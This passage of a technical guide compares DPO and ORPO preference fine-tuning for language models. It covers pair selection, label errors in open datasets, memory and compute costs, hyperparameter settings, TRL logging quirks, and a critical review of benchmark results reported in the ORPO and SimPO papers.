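Here r_w and r_l are the reward model's scores, e is the number of token edits that turn one answer into the other, and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. For the wine-stain pair, p is 6. If e is 14 and the rewards differ by 1, the DCRM is 0.231/21, or 0.011. Suppose another rejected answer copies the chosen one but recommends hot water instead of cold. If this pair has an edit distance of 1, a log-probability difference of 1 and a reward difference of 0.5, its DCRM is 0.041. The second pair scores higher because its answers differ in almost nothing but the mistake.

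Choosing the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the largest reward gap raised LLaMA-3.2's win rate from 22.8% to 24.8% when the pairs came from its own answers, but the same change made no difference for LLaMA-2. On the mixed pairs, LLaMA-3.2's win rate rose from 20.0% to 24.5%, though some of that gain may come from having more answers to choose from, because the original mixed pairs had only one answer from each model. Without the reward term, the method picked pairs that hardly differed, and LLaMA-2's win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%.

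Pan and colleagues found that the reward gap hardly matters when they held the chosen answers fixed. This is consistent with the result above, because selecting for a large gap from a pool usually also selects a better chosen answer.

Selecting pairs with DCRM could cause problems for DPO if the two answers are too similar. Pal and colleagues saw DPO lower the probability of the chosen answer on pairs that differed by only a few tokens. Huang and Goyal did not test that extreme, as their selected pairs still differed by more than 300 token edits on average. DCRM may also be unsuitable for ORPO, because it can pass over the best answer in favour of one closer to its partner, and the SFT term would then train the model on the weaker answer. It would be safer to keep the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and use DCRM only to pick the rejected one.

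### Label errors and the open datasets

The last two rows of Huang and Goyal's table use the same pairs of answers but different labels. ArmoRM scored Gemma's answer higher about 70% of the time, so always choosing Gemma reversed roughly 30% of ArmoRM's labels. LLaMA-3.2's win rate fell from 20.0% to 10.3%, although LLaMA-2's fell by less than a point. The reversed labels did more than add random noise, because every difference in style between the two models now distinguished the chosen answer from the rejected one. Gemma used more emojis, for example, and the trained models' answers reflected such differences.

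Many labels in public preference datasets may be unreliable. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five open datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, the model's rankings matched only 70% to 80% of the labels. The match was closer on the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easier to spot. A mismatch is not necessarily a labelling error, since reward models also make mistakes and many pairs are close in quality.

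The researchers then trained two SFT models on each dataset with the same settings. The table shows average scores across 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and instruction following.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| "ORPO" (orpo-dpo-mix-40k) | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
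| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The row labelled "ORPO" refers to a dataset by Maxime Labonne. Djuhera and colleagues trained on it with DPO, as they did with all the others, so their study contains no result for the ORPO loss. TuluDPO's lead may also be partly due to its size, roughly 270,000 pairs.

UltraMix is their own selection from the five. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen answer that the reward model preferred, then removed duplicates and the chosen answers with the lowest rewards. The resulting 170,000 pairs scored 54.2 on Llama, barely above TuluDPO. The larger gain came after they added 17,000 maths and code pairs and 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning. The final mixture beat TuluDPO on all eight models they tested, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because they chose the additions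 after seeing where the first version scored badly on the same benchmarks. The results still suggest that filtering can remove useful kinds of task along with the errors, so the mix of tasks is worth checking afterwards.

The two losses respond differently to a wrong label. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks against the label, and once the model has learned a sensible preference, those are mostly the wrongly labelled ones. If a random 25% of labels are wrong and the model cannot memorise which, the gradients from correct and wrong labels cancel when the implicit rewards differ by log 3, or about 1.1. ORPO with a small λ is less sensitive to how the two answers are ranked, but its SFT term trains the model to reproduce whichever answer is labelled as chosen. Swapping two good answers does little harm, but if the chosen answer is a wrong solution to a maths problem,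 the model learns to reproduce it. It therefore makes sense to filter first for correct labels when using DPO, and for the quality of the chosen answer when using ORPO.

### Demonstrations without pairs, and single ratings

Someone with good demonstrations but no rejected answers can sample the rejected answers from the model being trained. Huang and Goyal note that the self-play method SPIN succeeded with this approach, though other researchers had poor results when they labelled answers as preferred or rejected according to their source. A stronger model can also write the preferred answers, the rejected answers or both, as in some work on detecting software vulnerabilities.

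Pan and colleagues found that sampling rejected answers from the current model throughout DPO training adds little to plain SFT. On UltraFeedback, this version of DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6%, and further SFT on the same chosen answers reached 35.8%. On Open Assistant 2 the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. The reason is that when β is small, every pair has a weight of about one half, and the downward pushes on the model's own samples average out to zero:

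$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

This leaves SFT, which raises the probability of the demonstrations, plus a weak pull towards the reference model. SFT is therefore the sensible first choice when only demonstrations are available. Pan and colleagues did not test this with ORPO, but ORPO without its odds-ratio term is already SFT.

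When answers are rated individually, such as with a thumbs up or down, a high-rated and a low-rated answer to the same prompt can form a pair. Answers to different prompts cannot be paired, because the term β log Z(x) in DPO's derivation cancels only when both answers share a prompt. If each prompt has only one rated answer, SFT on the good answers is possible but leaves the bad ones unused.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses both. It takes DPO's implicit reward r̂ for each answer and compares it with a baseline z, which is β times the average KL divergence from the reference model:

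$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\begin{cases}-\lambda_w\,\sigma(\hat r-z)&\text{for a good answer}\\-\lambda_l\,\sigma(z-\hat r)&\text{for a bad answer}\end{cases}$$

The weights λ_w and λ_l can compensate for having many more ratings of one kind. (Meng and colleagues print the second term with a plus sign, which would train the model towards the bad answers.) When Meng and colleagues trained KTO and DPO on the same preference data, KTO's length-controlled win rate was 2.0 to 7.2 points lower than DPO's in all four set-ups. KTO is therefore a poor substitute for DPO when pairs exist, but the comparison is weak evidence of how KTO performs on data with only single ratings, which DPO cannot use.

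## Memory, settings and warning signs when running the training

Once the pairs are ready, the two losses differ mainly in how much memory and computation they need. DPO takes four forward passes per pair, because it runs both answers through the policy and the reference model. ORPO runs them through the policy alone, so it needs only two, as Hong and colleagues point out. This saves much less than half the time and memory, because most of both goes to the policy's backward pass, gradients and optimiser state, which ORPO also needs.

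### What one batch costs

Suppose training updates all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model with Adam, the usual optimiser, in mixed precision. Each parameter takes 2 bytes for a 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit master copy of the weight and 8 for the two running averages that Adam keeps. That comes to 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB in total. DPO also needs the 16-bit weights of its reference model, which take another 14 GB. DPO therefore needs 126 GB and ORPO 112 GB, or 11% less.

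These totals leave out activations, the intermediate values that the backward pass needs. Their size depends on the batch size and answer length, and is about the same for both methods. The policy's scores for every token in the vocabulary also take up memory. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 32-bit numbers, the scores for one pair of 2,048-token sequences take up 2.1 GB.

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. If one forward pass over one answer counts as one unit, ORPO needs two units for forward passes and four for backward passes on each pair of answers. DPO needs the same six units plus two for the reference model, so ORPO uses 25% less computation. Many runs use gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing activations during the backward pass. This adds two units to both methods and reduces ORPO's saving to 20%.

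The closest measurement is for SimPO, which, like ORPO, has no reference model and runs the same policy passes. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less peak memory per GPU than an ordinary implementation of DPO. Both figures fit the estimates above, so ORPO's savings are probably similar. A 7-billion-parameter reference model spread over eight GPUs takes up only 1.75 GB on each, which matters only if the run is already close to the memory limit.

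### Ways to avoid holding the reference model

The reference model never changes during training, so its log-probabilities for the answers in the dataset don't either. A program can compute them once, store two numbers per pair and remove the reference model from memory before training starts. For the 61,135 training pairs in UltraFeedback, the stored numbers take up less than half a megabyte. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO would then need no more memory than SimPO, but note that computing the log-probabilities in advance was not standard practice.

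Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes a setting in the open-source TRL training library, `precompute_ref_log_probs`, that computes the reference model's log probabilities before training starts. It saves no computation in a single epoch, because the reference model still has to process every answer once. Over three epochs it reduces DPO's computation from 24 units per pair to 20, compared with 18 for ORPO. The setting does not work with streamed datasets, with a reference model that changes during training, or with Liger Kernel, a set of GPU routines that Hugging Face says cuts memory use by 60%. If that figure is even roughly right for a given run, Liger Kernel saves far more memory than removing the reference model does.

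The other way is to train with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices, called an adapter. Switching the adapter off restores the original model, so one copy of the weights can serve as both policy and reference. The table shows the memory for weights, gradients and optimiser state in gigabytes, assuming an adapter with 40 million parameters.

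| Training method | ORPO | DPO with a separate reference model | DPO without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 7 billion parameters | 112 | 126 | 112 |
| LoRA, 16-bit base weights | 14.6 | 28.6 | 14.6 |
| LoRA, 4-bit base weights | 4.1 | 7.6 | 4.1 |

Keeping a separate reference model nearly doubles the memory needed for LoRA and is unnecessary. DPO still has to run the reference passes, however. They make up about a third of its computation with LoRA, compared with a quarter in full fine-tuning, because LoRA's backward pass computes no gradients for the frozen weights.

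If DPO continues to train the adapter from the SFT stage, switching that adapter off wrongly makes the base model the reference instead of the SFT model. Merging the SFT adapter into the weights before DPO, or keeping a frozen copy of it, avoids this. Hugging Face defines TRL's default reference as the policy's state before DPO training starts, which is usually the right one.

Checking the DPO loss before the first update catches most mistakes with the reference model. The loss should be 0.693 on any batch, because the policy and the reference model are still identical. A different value means that the two models differ or processed the text differently, for example with different chat templates. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, would also cause a mismatch, but TRL turns it off by default.

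Keeping the policy's weights only in 16 bits saves memory but is risky at the learning rates DPO uses. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. At a learning rate of one millionth, a weight of 0.01 changes by about 0.01%, but the common bfloat16 format can't represent changes smaller than about 0.4%. Rounding would discard most of the updates. TRL avoids this by loading a model in 32-bit precision when the user gives only its name. The reference model receives no updates, so it can safely use 16 bits, which takes 14 GB instead of 28.

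### The cost of the whole pipeline

ORPO's main claim to efficiency is that it can skip the separate SFT stage. Whether this reduces the pipeline's total compute depends on the number of epochs. The table uses the same units as before and assumes no gradient checkpointing and answers of equal length. For each preference pair, one epoch of SFT on the chosen answers takes 3 units of compute, one of ORPO takes 6 and one of DPO takes 8.

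| Pipeline | Example | Units per preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO, 1 epoch | Hong and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 6 |
| SFT, 1 epoch, then DPO, 1 epoch | Gorbatovski and colleagues, UltraFeedback only | 11 |
| ORPO, 2 epochs | Gorbatovski and colleagues, from the base model | 12 |
| SFT, 1 epoch, then DPO, 3 epochs | Hong and colleagues | 27 |
| ORPO, 10 epochs | Hong and colleagues, other models | 60 |

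With one epoch for each stage, ORPO takes a little over half as much compute as SFT followed by DPO. A second epoch of ORPO removes that advantage. Hong and colleagues' general recipe allowed ten epochs of ORPO, which takes more than twice as much compute as their DPO pipeline. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss, so the selected ORPO model may have needed far fewer than ten epochs. They selected DPO checkpoints the same way, usually from the first or second epoch because the evaluation loss rose from the third.

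A large SFT dataset changes the comparison. In another set of experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues first ran SFT on 207,865 UltraChat conversations, which adds about 10 units per UltraFeedback pair. SFT and DPO together then take about 18 units, and replacing DPO with ORPO while keeping the SFT stage would reduce this to 16. They also found that training on 5% to 10% of UltraChat reached at least 95% of the full-data score, so a much smaller SFT stage may be enough.

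Tuning hyperparameters adds to the compute needed, but DPO has an advantage because all its trials can start from the same SFT model. Six one-epoch DPO trials, including the shared SFT run, take 3 + 6 × 8 = 51 units. Six two-epoch ORPO trials from the base model take 72 units, though one-epoch trials would take 36. Anyone who already has a suitable instruction-tuned model can skip SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that a single run took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, but their whole study used about 651 GPU-days.

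### Starting values

The next table brings together the settings from three studies. Learning rates are in the usual shorthand, in which 5e-6 means 0.000005.

| Setting | Hong and colleagues | Meng and colleagues | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT learning rate | 1e-5 | 2e-5 | 6e-6 |
| DPO β | 0.1 | Tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 | Tried 0.001 to 0.1; best 0.003 to 0.05 |
| DPO learning rate | 5e-6 | Tried 3e-7 to 1e-6 | Best 3e-7 to 1e-6 |
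| DPO epochs | Up to 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ORPO λ | 0.1 (Mistral-7B), 0.2 (Llama-2-7B), 0.25 (Phi-2) | Tried 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 | Tried 0.1 to 1; best 1 |
| ORPO learning rate, base model | 8e-6 | Not used | Tried 6e-6 to 1e-5; best 1e-5 |
| ORPO learning rate, after SFT | Not used | Tried 3e-7 to 1e-6 | Tried 5e-7 to 1e-6; best 1e-6 |
| ORPO epochs | Up to 10; 1 for Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 or 2 |

The right learning rate for ORPO depends on the starting model. A base model still has to learn to answer requests, and the rates that work for it are about ten times those that work after SFT. A rate copied from an example for an instruction-tuned model can therefore easily undertrain a base model. EasyDeL's *Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) Trainer*, a guide to another training library, uses 1e-6 in its example, which is reasonable because it starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

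Hong and colleagues' learning rate for DPO is five times the highest value in either later study, so it is not a good default. The best rate also varies between model families. With Llama models, Gorbatovski and colleagues got steadily worse results as they lowered the rate from 1e-6 to 5e-7. With Mistral-7B, the best rate was 3e-7, the lowest they tried. It makes sense to try both 3e-7 and 1e-6 before adjusting anything else. Adapters need higher rates, and Hugging Face suggests about 1e-5 for DPO with LoRA.

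The common default of 0.1 for β is probably too high for long answers. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, the best β was 0.05 on Reddit summaries and 0.01 on UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback, the best β was 0.003 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.005 for Mistral-7B. Length may explain part of the difference between the two datasets, because DPO sums log-ratios over the tokens and summaries are short. For chat-length answers, 0.01 is a reasonable starting value, and for very short ones, 0.05 or 0.1.

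At the lowest of these values, 0.003, β hardly restrains the policy. The log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers must differ by 1,000 before the gradient's weight on a pair falls to 0.05. For two 300-token answers, the log-probability per token would have to shift by an average of about 1.7 in opposite directions, which is very unlikely in a short run. Every pair therefore keeps a weight of about one half, and only the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the model moves.

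The studies differ more on λ. Hong and colleagues used 0.1 to 0.25 for their main models, while 1.0 worked best for Gorbatovski and colleagues, especially after two epochs. They started from different base models and chose their settings differently, so neither result shows which value is better in general. A λ of 0.1 or 0.2 is the more cautious choice for maths, extraction and other tasks with few right answers, since larger values can make the chosen answers less likely. For general chat, 1.0 is also worth trying.

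| Setting | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|
| DPO β | The policy moves far from the reference model and may lose other skills | The policy stays close to the reference model and learns little |
| ORPO λ | Training is almost plain SFT | Chosen answers may become less likely along with the rejected ones |
| Learning rate | The margin hardly grows, or a base model doesn't learn to answer | The text becomes repetitive or incoherent, and other skills decline |
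| Epochs | The model has not finished learning | Loss on held-out pairs rises |

A model can improve as it moves further from the reference model. In Meng and colleagues' experiments with Mistral-7B, lowering DPO's β increased the KL divergence but also raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2. They suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not help. There is more reason to limit the movement of a stronger starting model, because training could damage more of its existing ability.

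Meng and colleagues tried batches of 32, 64 and 128 pairs and one to three epochs. A batch of 128 and one epoch generally worked best for all the methods they compared. By default, TRL's DPO trainer runs for three epochs, with no learning-rate warm-up and no evaluation during training, and saves a checkpoint every 500 steps. With a batch of 128, one epoch of UltraFeedback is 478 updates, so the first epoch would end before TRL saved anything.

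For DPO, TRL by default limits the prompt and answer together to 1,024 tokens and cuts off the end of anything longer. Training then leaves out the end of a long answer, and if the prompt fills all the space, no answer is left to train on. For UltraFeedback, Hong and colleagues and Meng and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens, while Gorbatovski and colleagues allowed 4,096. Hong and colleagues also removed examples whose prompts were longer than 1,024 tokens.

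### When "beta" means λ

In TRL, the `beta` setting has different meanings in the two trainers. For DPO it is β, but for ORPO it is the ORPO paper's λ, the weight of the odds-ratio term, as Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains. The ORPO example there sets `beta` to 0.1, which is also DPO's default, so the two configuration files can look identical. Copying a well-tuned DPO value such as 0.003 into the ORPO trainer would practically reduce ORPO to SFT.

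Other libraries use different conventions for the ORPO coefficient. Swift documents it as lambda. EasyDeL's formula has no SFT term, and beta multiplies the log odds ratio inside the logistic function. Gorbatovski and colleagues also put beta inside the logistic function in their two-stage version of ORPO, and they warn that some codebases use the name for the weight instead.

The coefficient's position affects how long training keeps pushing a pair apart. With a coefficient of 0.1 in either position, the gradient of the odds-ratio term with respect to the log odds ratio is 0.05 in size when the two answers have equal odds. When the log odds ratio reaches 3, the gradient falls to 0.005 if the coefficient is outside the logistic function, but only to 0.043 if it is inside. Gorbatovski and colleagues' best values of 0.2 to 0.7 were for a β inside the function, so they are not suitable for TRL's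 `beta`. The safest way to check the coefficient's position is to read the line of code that computes the loss, or to work out the loss for one pair by hand.

The two trainers also have different levels of support. Hugging Face's *TRL*, the library's index page, marks the ORPO trainer as experimental but not the DPO trainer. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* says that the stable part of the library follows semantic versioning, so changes that break existing code should come only with a new major version. It makes no such promise for the experimental part. Earlier releases had the ORPO trainer at `trl.ORPOTrainer`, but Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer* now imports it from `trl.experimental.orpo`, so older scripts may fail.

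The experimental label on TRL's ORPO trainer refers to how the code is maintained and is little guide to how well ORPO works. TRL's PPO trainer has the same label, although PPO is much older than DPO. Anyone planning to use ORPO long term should pin the library version or keep a copy of the loss code, which is only a few lines long.

### What to log

Six measurements are enough to detect most problems: the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answers, the margin between them, the ranking accuracy, the NLL of the chosen answers and the length of newly generated answers. The first five should come from both training and held-out pairs. Some of TRL's names for these measurements are easy to misread.

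| Measurement | DPO trainer | ORPO trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected log-probabilities | `logps/chosen`, `logps/rejected` | `rewards/chosen`, `rewards/rejected`, both multiplied by λ |
| Margin | `rewards/margins`, multiplied by β | `log_odds_chosen` |
| Ranking accuracy | `rewards/accuracies` | `rewards/accuracies` |
| NLL of the chosen answers | Calculate from the log-probabilities and lengths | `nll_loss` |
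| Length of new answers | Generate answers and measure them | Generate answers and measure them |

According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the "rewards" in the ORPO trainer are the policy's log-probabilities multiplied by `beta`, with no reference model. Raising `beta` from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore makes the reward curves five times as large even if the model is the same. Accuracies also can't be compared between the ORPO and DPO trainers, because they are calculated differently. In ORPO, a pair counts as correct if the policy gives the chosen answer the higher log-probability, whereas in DPO the chosen answer's log-probability must have risen relative to the rejected answer's since training began.

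The name `log_odds_ratio` is also misleading. The log odds ratio itself is `log_odds_chosen`, while `log_odds_ratio` is the logarithm of the logistic function applied to that value, which equals −L_OR. It is always negative, equals −0.693 when the two answers have the same odds, and should rise towards zero.

The total loss can be misleading in both methods. In DPO, its scale depends on β. If the log-ratios of the two answers differ by 30, the loss is 0.049 when β is 0.1 but 0.649 when β is 0.003. The second run looks as if it has learned almost nothing, although the model has changed just as much. Dividing the margin by β makes it comparable between runs.

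When λ is small, ORPO's total loss is almost entirely NLL. In the earlier worked example, with λ at 0.1, the total was 1.062. If the model lost all preference for the chosen answer while the NLL stayed the same, the total would rise by only 0.007. The checkpoint with the lowest total loss is therefore the one that best imitates the chosen answers, which may not be the one that best avoids the rejected ones.

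Generating answers to perhaps 100 fixed prompts every 100 updates or so is enough to track answer length. The same answers show how often the model reaches the token limit, repeats itself or ignores the requested format. A set generated before training is a useful baseline.

### What failure looks like

The table lists common warning signs and a first change to try for each. Changing one setting at a time makes it easier to see what helped.

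| Loss | Warning sign | Likely cause | First thing to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | The loss before the first update is not 0.693 | Wrong reference model, or different text processing | Correct the reference model or its stored values |
| DPO | The margin divided by β stays near zero | Learning rate too low | Raise it, up to about 1e-6 |
| DPO | Both log-probabilities fall and task scores drop | Probability is moving to worse answers | Add an NLL term |
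| DPO | Training loss falls but held-out loss rises | The model is memorising the pairs | Use an earlier checkpoint and fewer epochs |
| DPO | Answers grow longer but not better | Chosen answers are longer than rejected ones | Balance the lengths in the data |
| ORPO | NLL hardly falls and a base model still rambles | Learning rate too low, or answers cut off | Check the answer endings, then raise the rate to about 8e-6 |
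| ORPO | NLL falls but the log odds ratio stays flat | λ too low | Raise λ to 0.5 |
| ORPO | The log odds ratio rises but so does NLL | λ too high | Halve λ |
| ORPO | Training NLL falls but held-out NLL rises | Too many epochs | Use an earlier checkpoint |
| Either | Repetitive or broken text | Learning rate too high | Halve the learning rate |

Some of these signs, such as a fall in both log-probabilities with DPO, are harmless on their own. If task scores drop too, TRL can add the NLL term by using a weighted sum of its `sigmoid` loss (ordinary DPO) and its `sft` loss. With ORPO at λ = 0.1, a small gap between the answers is normal, so a flat log odds ratio matters mainly if the model still writes the kind of answer that people rejected.

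Training curves can't replace a test of skills that the preference data doesn't cover. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs labelled by PairRM, the model improved on AlpacaEval 2, but its maths accuracy on GSM8K fell from 68.7% to 49.8%. They suggest possible causes including the training data, the settings and a mismatch between the chat templates used in training and testing. Testing the model on a small set of maths problems before and after training, with the right template, would reveal such a drop.

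## Benchmark results reported by the authors of ORPO and SimPO

Two papers from 2024 shaped early expectations of DPO and ORPO, but they reported conflicting results. In the ORPO paper, Hong and colleagues reported that ORPO beat DPO in most of their comparisons. In the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues found that DPO beat ORPO in all four of their set-ups on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and newer ones have long overtaken them, so the differences between methods now matter more than the absolute scores.

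### ORPO against released chat models

Hong and colleagues used ORPO to train the base models Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback alone. The table gives raw win rates, with standard errors in brackets. AlpacaEval 1, the older version of the test, compares answers with those of text-davinci-003, a weaker OpenAI model. The scores for Llama-2 Chat and Zephyr come from the public leaderboard.

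| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT | 0.11% (0.06) | 48.37% (1.77) |
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 0.78% (0.22) | 50.63% (1.77) |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 6.35% (0.74) | 71.80% (1.59) |
| Llama-2-7B, ORPO | 9.44% (0.85) | 81.26% (1.37) |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | 4.96% (0.67) | 71.34% (1.59) |
| Llama-2 Chat 13B | 7.70% (0.83) | 81.09% (1.38) |
| Mistral-ORPO-α | 11.33% (0.97) | 87.92% (1.14) |
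| Mistral-ORPO-β | 12.20% (0.98) | 91.41% (1.15) |
| Zephyr α | 8.35% (0.87) | 85.76% (1.23) |
| Zephyr β | 10.99% (0.96) | 90.60% (1.03) |

Zephyr β is a chat model that another team built from Mistral-7B, using SFT on UltraChat and then DPO on UltraFeedback. Mistral-ORPO-β beat it by 1.21 points on AlpacaEval 2. If the errors in the two scores are independent, that gap has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it could easily be chance. The models also differ in more than the loss. Zephyr's makers used extra data and their own settings, and Mistral-ORPO-β was trained on the cleaned version of UltraFeedback. Mistral-ORPO-α, which was trained on the original version, led Zephyr β by only 0.34 points on AlpacaEval 2 and trailed it by 2.7 on AlpacaEval 1.

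The comparison still reflects well on ORPO, which brought a base model to roughly Zephyr's level in one training stage, with a single epoch on about 61,000 preference pairs.

On MT-Bench, the two Mistral-ORPO models scored 7.23 and 7.32, although their training data contained no multi-turn conversations. Hong and colleagues describe these scores as comparable to those of Llama-2-Chat-70B and Claude. The models were weak at coding and maths, which they attribute to a lack of training data. On IFEval, Mistral-ORPO-β followed every instruction in 52.9% of prompts under strict scoring, against 50.1% for Mistral-ORPO-α. Hong and colleagues didn't run either test on a DPO model they had trained themselves, so these scores don't help in choosing between the losses.

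### The weak DPO baselines

Phi-2 is the only model on which Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with their own DPO run and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. ORPO scored 6.35%, equivalent to winning about 51 of the 805 prompts. DPO scored 0.78%, equivalent to about six wins, and SFT scored 0.11%, equivalent to about one. The gap between ORPO and DPO is much too large to be chance.

But the DPO pipeline seems to have barely worked on Phi-2. It raised the model's AlpacaEval 1 score by 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error. When Meng and colleagues ran DPO after SFT, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 6.2% to 12.5% for Mistral-7B and from 4.6% to 15.5% for Llama-3-8B. Those models are larger and had a longer SFT stage, so smaller gains on Phi-2 would not be surprising. Still, Phi-2 reached 6.35% on AlpacaEval 2 with ORPO, so it was capable of more than it achieved with DPO.

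One likely reason for ORPO's lead over DPO on Phi-2 is the DPO learning rate of 5e-6, five times the highest that Meng and colleagues later tried. Another is the amount of training. The DPO pipeline gave Phi-2 one epoch of SFT on the chosen answers, while ORPO could train on the same answers for up to ten epochs. With λ at 0.25, ORPO is still largely SFT, so part of its lead may come from the extra epochs rather than the odds ratio. An SFT run of equal length would have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't report one.

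Hong and colleagues write that they could not evaluate the outputs of the baseline Llama-2 SFT model or the DPO model built on it, but they do not say what was wrong. They take this failure as support for ORPO, which learned the task from the same limited data. A fault in the set-up seems more likely than a shortage of data, since Gorbatovski and colleagues later got most of the benefit of SFT from 10,000 to 20,000 conversations, far fewer than the 61,000 answers available here. The SFT learning rate is probably not the cause, because Meng and colleagues got working models with a rate twice as high. Whatever the cause, the SFT model failed before DPO began, so the failure is not evidence against the DPO loss.

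### Win rates from a reward model

Hong and colleagues also trained OPT models of three sizes with SFT, PPO, DPO and ORPO, once on HH-RLHF and once on UltraFeedback. A reward model scored the answers to the test prompts. The table shows how often ORPO's answer scored higher than the other method's.

| Dataset | Model | ORPO over SFT | ORPO over PPO | ORPO over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | OPT-125M | 84.0% | 66.1% | 41.7% |
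| HH-RLHF | OPT-350M | 82.7% | 79.4% | 49.4% |
| HH-RLHF | OPT-1.3B | 78.0% | 65.9% | 70.9% |
| UltraFeedback | OPT-125M | 73.2% | 71.4% | 48.8% |
| UltraFeedback | OPT-350M | 80.5% | 85.8% | 50.5% |
| UltraFeedback | OPT-1.3B | 69.4% | 65.7% | 57.8% |

DPO was ahead at the smallest model size on both datasets, the two methods were nearly tied at the middle size, and ORPO won at the largest. Hong and colleagues conclude that ORPO's advantage over DPO grows with model size.

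Three model sizes are weak evidence that ORPO's advantage over DPO grows with scale. The DPO learning rate was the same for all three, and larger models generally need lower rates, so a rate that was too high could produce the same trend by hurting the 1.3-billion-parameter model most. The win rates against DPO varied by less than a point over three rounds of sampling, but a fresh training run could well change them more. If the trend were real and continued, ORPO should also win comfortably at 7 or 8 billion parameters, but Meng and colleagues did not find this.

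The judge had learned from the same preference data as the models it scored, including any quirks in that data. This doesn't necessarily favour ORPO, because DPO learned from the same pairs, but it makes the 70.9% figure weak evidence that people would prefer ORPO's answers.

The sampling temperature of 1.0 may have helped ORPO more directly. At that temperature, a model that spreads its probability widely often picks poor tokens, and Hong and colleagues suggest that DPO produces a smoother token distribution than ORPO. They based this on the diversity measurements below, which come from other models, so it may not hold for OPT.

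### Diversity of the answers

To measure diversity, Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 AlpacaEval prompts at a temperature of 1.0. They turned each answer into a vector with Gemini-Pro, a Google model, and computed the average cosine similarity between vectors. A higher average means the answers are more alike.

| Model | Answers to the same prompt | Answers to different prompts |
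|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 0.801 | 0.602 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.891 | 0.517 |
| Llama-2, SFT then DPO | 0.889 | 0.566 |
| Llama-2, ORPO | 0.901 | 0.509 |

Models trained with ORPO gave more similar answers to the same prompt than models trained with DPO, but less similar answers to different prompts. Hong and colleagues infer that ORPO makes answers more specific to the instruction.

The weak baselines are again a problem. A weak model that drifts off topic will give varied answers to one prompt and similar, vague answers to many prompts, which is the pattern DPO shows here. The Phi-2 DPO model won under 1% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons. The Llama-2 row is even stranger, because it appears to cover the same model whose outputs were unusable on AlpacaEval.

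The formula in the paper is also wrong as printed. It sums the similarities of all N(N − 1)/2 pairs, divides by N(N − 1) and then halves the result, so it cannot exceed 0.25, yet every reported value is above 0.5. The reported values are probably plain averages, in which case the order of the models is unaffected. If ORPO does narrow the range of answers to a prompt, that would matter mainly to someone who wants to sample several different answers from the trained model, for instance to build new preference pairs.

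### DPO and ORPO in the SimPO paper

Meng and colleagues compared nine preference-training methods in four settings. In the two Base settings, they ran SFT on UltraChat and then preference training on UltraFeedback. In the two Instruct settings, they used the released chat models and PairRM-labelled pairs described earlier. In table cells with two figures, the first is for DPO and the second is for ORPO. The MT-Bench scores shown use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

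| Setting | Length-controlled win rate before training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4% | 15.1% / 14.7% | 12.5% / 12.2% | 10.4% / 7.0% | 5.9 / 5.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% / 24.5% | 24.9% / 24.9% | 16.3% / 20.8% | 6.3 / 6.4 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2% | 18.2% / 12.2% | 15.5% / 10.6% | 15.9% / 10.8% | 6.5 / 6.1 |
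| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% / 28.5% | 37.9% / 27.4% | 32.6% / 25.8% | 7.0 / 6.8 |

DPO has the higher length-controlled win rate in every row. The standard deviations are between 0.9 and 1.4 points, so its leads of 0.4 and 2.3 points on Mistral could be noise, but its leads of 6.0 and 11.8 points on Llama-3 are too large for that. On Arena-Hard, the two methods' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in any setting, so sampling error is unlikely to explain either ORPO's win on Mistral-Instruct or DPO's three wins.

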